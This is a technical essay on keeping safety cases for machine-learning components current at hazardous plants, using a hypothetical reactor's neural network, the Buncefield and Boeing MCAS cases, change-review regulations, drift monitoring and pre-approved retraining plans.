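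This procedure works only if somebody starts it. A new thermocouple needs a purchase order and a technician, so several people know about it in advance. Retraining may need only a developer and a few hours, and the plant's engineers might never hear about it unless the company treats the model as equipment. Data drift happens without anyone deciding to make a change, so nobody requests a review.

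If the model runs on a supplier's server, the company can check for unannounced updates by sending the model the same 50 sets of old measurements every morning. A fixed model gives the same answers each time, so a different answer means something has changed. Identical answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new version might differ only on other inputs.

Change reviews can also miss reorganisations. In its guidance on organisational change, HSE reports that companies often analyse these changes less thoroughly than changes to the plant. If the company closed its laboratory and the monthly catalyst tests lapsed, the entry "laboratory-tested within the past month" would become false even though nobody had changed the reactor.

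### The padlock at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England with petrol. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was set to trigger three alarms as it rose. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves if the tank became too full. Both failed, according to *Buncefield*, the 2011 report on the underlying causes by the regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck below all three alarm levels while the tank continued to fill, and the switch didn't operate. By 5:37 petrol was overflowing, and shortly after 6:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

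The switch had a test lever, which was horizontal in normal use. Raising it simulated a full tank. Lowering it tested switches that detect low levels, but on this tank it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. The manufacturer didn't tell its customers how important the padlock was, and the contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the switch could pass a test and stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever.

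Before the accident, the manufacturer had redesigned the switch in a way that made the padlock critical, and the contractor had fitted the new switch in July 2004. The COMAH Competent Authority thinks a rigorous design review could have removed the fault, and that replacing the switches should have gone through a formal management of change process, which would have covered how to test the new ones.

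Other descriptions of the site were wrong too. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. The safety report stated that the containment walls around the tanks complied with industry codes, but some of the joints were neither leakproof nor fire-resistant.

Buncefield shows that a genuine test result can't support a claim if the description omits the state the equipment must be in to work. Trace links might not have prevented the explosion, because nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered, so nobody could have recorded a link to it. The gauge had also stuck 14 times in little more than three months, and people at the site had tolerated it.

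### More authority for MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could lower the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. During development, Boeing raised the limit on the stabiliser's movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this was much more than the original safety assessment specified.

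Boeing's hazard analysis had classified an unintended movement as "Major". According to the investigators' conclusions in AirInsight, this classification did not require a more rigorous analysis. AirlineRatings reports that, because of it, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine repeated activations. Those checks were the most likely to show that the classification was wrong.

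The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the safety assessments were not consistently updated when MCAS changed. It also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking thoroughly that they still applied.

Only some of the people who needed to know about the change were told. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about it, but key certification engineers told government auditors that they did not. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and that Boeing had not identified MCAS as one. Yet the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses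 in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process.

The reactor's company would make a similar change if it let the network adjust the feed valve but kept the hazard analysis for a network that only advises. The comparison is limited because MCAS was conventional software, and anyone with the right document could compare 2.5 degrees with 0.6. Retraining can change a network's behaviour just as much without changing any number in its specification.

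Updating the assessment might not have been enough either. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Analysts who entered the new limit but kept this assumption might have reached the same classification.

### When the law requires a revision

Most major-hazard rules require a review after certain changes and at fixed intervals. None of the rules below mentions retraining, so the last column is an interpretation.

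| Rule | Changes covered | Regular review | Does retraining count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH, regulation 10 | Modifications that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards | At least every five years | Yes, if a worse network could have such consequences |
| British offshore regulations | "Material" changes to the safety case | At least every five years | Unclear for routine retraining |
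| OSHA's process safety standard | Changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except replacements in kind | Hazard analysis at least every five years | Depends on the design specification |
| British nuclear site licence | Modifications that may affect safety | Usually every ten years | Yes, if the model may affect safety |

The American exception for replacements in kind could exempt retraining by accident. A replacement in kind is one that "satisfies the design specification". If the specification requires only an estimate of unreacted feed every 10 seconds, every retrained version satisfies it and the company can skip the procedure. If the specification includes SR-1, the limit of one dangerous underestimate in 100 batches, nobody knows whether a new version satisfies it until the test batches are complete. The company would be wise to treat every retraining as a change.

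The regulator has more control offshore. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a safety case revision that makes a material change has no effect until the competent authority accepts it, and the duty holder must normally submit it at least three months in advance. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the offshore trade body OEUK, quotes HSE's view that a material change is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written for earlier regulations, gives new technology and new operational risk controls as examples.

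Installing a neural network to estimate the liquid level in a platform's separator would probably be a material change. Routine retraining is harder to classify. If a company retrained the network every three months and each version counted as material, it would have to submit each new version at about the time it could start using the previous one.

The five-yearly offshore review is broader. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, it is meant to give confidence that the safety case is still "fundamentally sound". Regulation 23 requires the duty holder to send the regulator a summary, normally within 28 days.

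British nuclear operators must grade modifications by their safety significance. Grading could also work well for retraining machine-learning components if the grade reflects the harm a bad version could do. A grade based on how much the developers changed would be misleading, because a small change to the training data can have large effects.

Drift isn't a modification under any of these rules. COMAH comes closest to covering it, because *Safety Reports for Upper Tier Establishments* requires a review when new facts about safety, including lessons from near misses, justify one. A chart showing that the reactor's network now reads 5 kilograms low would be a new fact, but someone would have to make the chart first. Otherwise the drift could continue until the next regular review, by which time the reactor might have run 2,000 batches.

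### From catalyst A to catalyst B

Engineers usually update a safety system by analysing the impact of the change and then rechecking whatever it affects. With trace links, the analysis has four steps:

1. Give the changed item a new version number, so that every link to the old version is out of date.
2. Follow the links to everything that depends on the item, then to everything that depends on those items.
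3. Decide which of these items are still valid, and record the reasons.
4. Repeat the tests and analyses that are no longer valid, and have someone approve the results.

Suppose the company wants to switch to catalyst B, which makes the feed react faster. The catalyst is part of the operating domain, D-2, so D-2 moves from version 2 to version 3. Hazard record H-3 and batch log E-1 link directly to D-2. Requirement SR-2 depends on H-3, and claim C-5 depends on E-1, so the search finds four of the ten items in the earlier example.

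It misses the most dangerous consequence, which is that the feed interlock's old setting can let in too much feed. The chemists calculated the 80-kilogram limit on unreacted feed for catalyst A. Catalyst B releases the heat faster, so suppose the limit falls to 60 kilograms. Up to 12 kilograms more can enter before the interlock closes its valve, so the old setting of 68 would allow 80 kilograms into the vessel, 20 above the new limit. The new setting has to be 48 kilograms or lower. The display's alarm, at 50, must also come down, or the interlock will act before the operator hears anything.

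The search could not find the limit because the system description never listed it as an item. The company should add the limit to the description and link it to H-1, SR-1, and the alarm, interlock and trip settings.

The network might be fairly safe after the switch to catalyst B. Feed reacts faster with this catalyst, so less of it builds up than in the training data, and the network would tend to overestimate the buildup. An engineer who examined only the network could conclude that the switch was harmless.

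The company can keep some of its evidence:

| Item | Still valid | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Checks on the software around the model | Retrain and test with catalyst B |
| Batch log | A record of how the old model performed with catalyst A | 299 clean batches with the new model and catalyst B |
| Feed interlock | Failure records; the heat calculation, because a catalyst doesn't change the total heat from each kilogram of feed | Setting |
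| High-temperature trip | Sensor, wiring and test records | Check that 90 °C is still early enough |
| Relief system | Inspection records | Check that it can cope with a faster reaction |
| Operator trials | The simulator, after chemists update it | Repeat with the new alarm and less time to respond |

Retraining is difficult because the company has no batches with catalyst B. It could start by feeding slowly on a fixed schedule while the laboratory measures the unreacted feed. But little unreacted feed builds up in slow batches, so the company would then have to raise the feed rate in steps, with the laboratory measuring at each step.

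Adelard expects any change to the inputs of the training process to require complete revalidation of the model. A change elsewhere in the plant can also make the training and test data unsuitable, even if the model is unchanged. Adelard therefore suggests that keeping the justification up to date may be feasible only where the company expects few changes. If the company changed the reactor's catalyst every two years, the 299 test batches would take at least nine months of each two-year period, so the company might reasonably prefer the slow schedule.

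### Watching for drift

A drift monitor compares recent data with a reference period. It can track the inputs, such as the share of running time below 65 °C, which is normally about 5%. This would show that a new product runs cooler, but not that the catalyst has aged.

To detect an ageing catalyst, the company has to compare the network's estimates with measurements. Suppose the laboratory measures unreacted feed once in each batch, and the network's errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. The average error over *n* batches then has a standard deviation of 4/√*n*, which is 1 kilogram for 16 batches (about two weeks of production). The company could investigate whenever a 16-batch average was more than 3 kilograms low. With no drift, this would cause a false alarm about once in 30 years. If the estimates became 5 kilograms low on average, each set of 16 would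 have about a 98% chance of triggering an investigation.

Counting dangerous underestimates would take much longer. SR-1 allows about four a year. If the rate doubled, the company might see eight in a year, but an unchanged network would also produce eight or more in about one year out of 20.

An overall average can hide a problem that occurs only in unusual batches. If one batch in 20 runs cool and the estimates for those batches became 20 kilograms too low, the average would move by only 1 kilogram. The company should therefore plot cool batches separately and investigate any whose estimate is more than 12 kilograms low.

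Developers can also make a model less sensitive to drift. According to Adelard, training on a wide range of conditions may help the model cope when conditions change, but training on a narrow range may improve accuracy. Statistical methods for monitoring drift are well established, but Adelard still lists the management of changing AI systems as a research topic.

### Approving changes in advance

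After a monitor detects drift, the company will probably want to retrain the network, and someone has to approve the new version. Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a device, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

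A plan for the reactor might allow developers to retrain the network on recent batches with catalyst A, using the same inputs and type of model. A new catalyst, a different sensor, a higher alarm threshold or giving the network control of the feed valve would still need a full review. The plan would also specify the test for the retrained network and when to return to the old version.

The test must limit the number of attempts. A network right at the limit of SR-1 has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-batch test. If the developers try ten such networks with unrelated errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The developers should therefore use fresh batches for each attempt or accept a limit on the number of versions they try.

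The FDA's scheme shows that a regulator can approve changes this way, but authorisation means only that the regulator found the plan acceptable, not that the later updates were safe. The reactor also produces only 400 batches a year, while the manufacturer of a widely used imaging device may be able to collect thousands of new cases.

British offshore law may already leave room for something similar. If the accepted safety case described the retraining procedure and its limits, a duty holder could argue that a new version within those limits didn't change the basis of acceptance. HSE could disagree, so the duty holder would need to discuss this with HSE beforehand. An agreement would at least avoid what happened with MCAS, where the manufacturer decided which changes were significant.

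### Safety cases that update from operating data

Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for a safety case that stays current as the system changes. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this, the company shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that safety indicators have stayed within limits agreed in advance. Software would add new test and monitoring results to the case automatically.

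The comparison between versions is a weak check because small samples rarely give statistically significant results. Suppose the old network made no dangerous underestimates in 100 batches and the new one makes five in 100. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. This makes it easier for a company to pass by testing less. A better rule would require the company to show that the new version meets SR-1. In a different pattern, Lee and colleagues use a non-inferiority test, which similarly requires developers to show that a system is no more than a stated amount worse than its comparator.

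The case study is a system that evaluates government tenders. It illustrates the method, but it can't show whether the method would work at a hazardous plant.

A more basic objection is that automatic updating weakens independent review. A reviewer approves one version of the argument, and if the case changes after every batch, there will be 400 newer versions within a year. The company may also have chosen indicators that stay within their limits while something else goes wrong. The COMAH Competent Authority found a similar weakness in Buncefield's audits, which checked that management systems existed but not whether people used them or whether they worked.

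Lee and colleagues partly address this by proposing a separate tool that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check each safety case. That would help, but checks that used the same faulty laboratory data as the company could miss the same problem.

A reasonable compromise is to let software withdraw a claim but never strengthen or restore one. If the 16-batch average crossed its limit, the software would mark C-5 as unsupported, and the operators would feed slowly on a fixed schedule until an engineer had investigated. A run of good batches could not strengthen the claim from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 unless an independent reviewer agreed. False alarms would slow some batches unnecessarily. Ten unrelated indicators, each giving a false alarm once in 30 years, would together give one about every three years.
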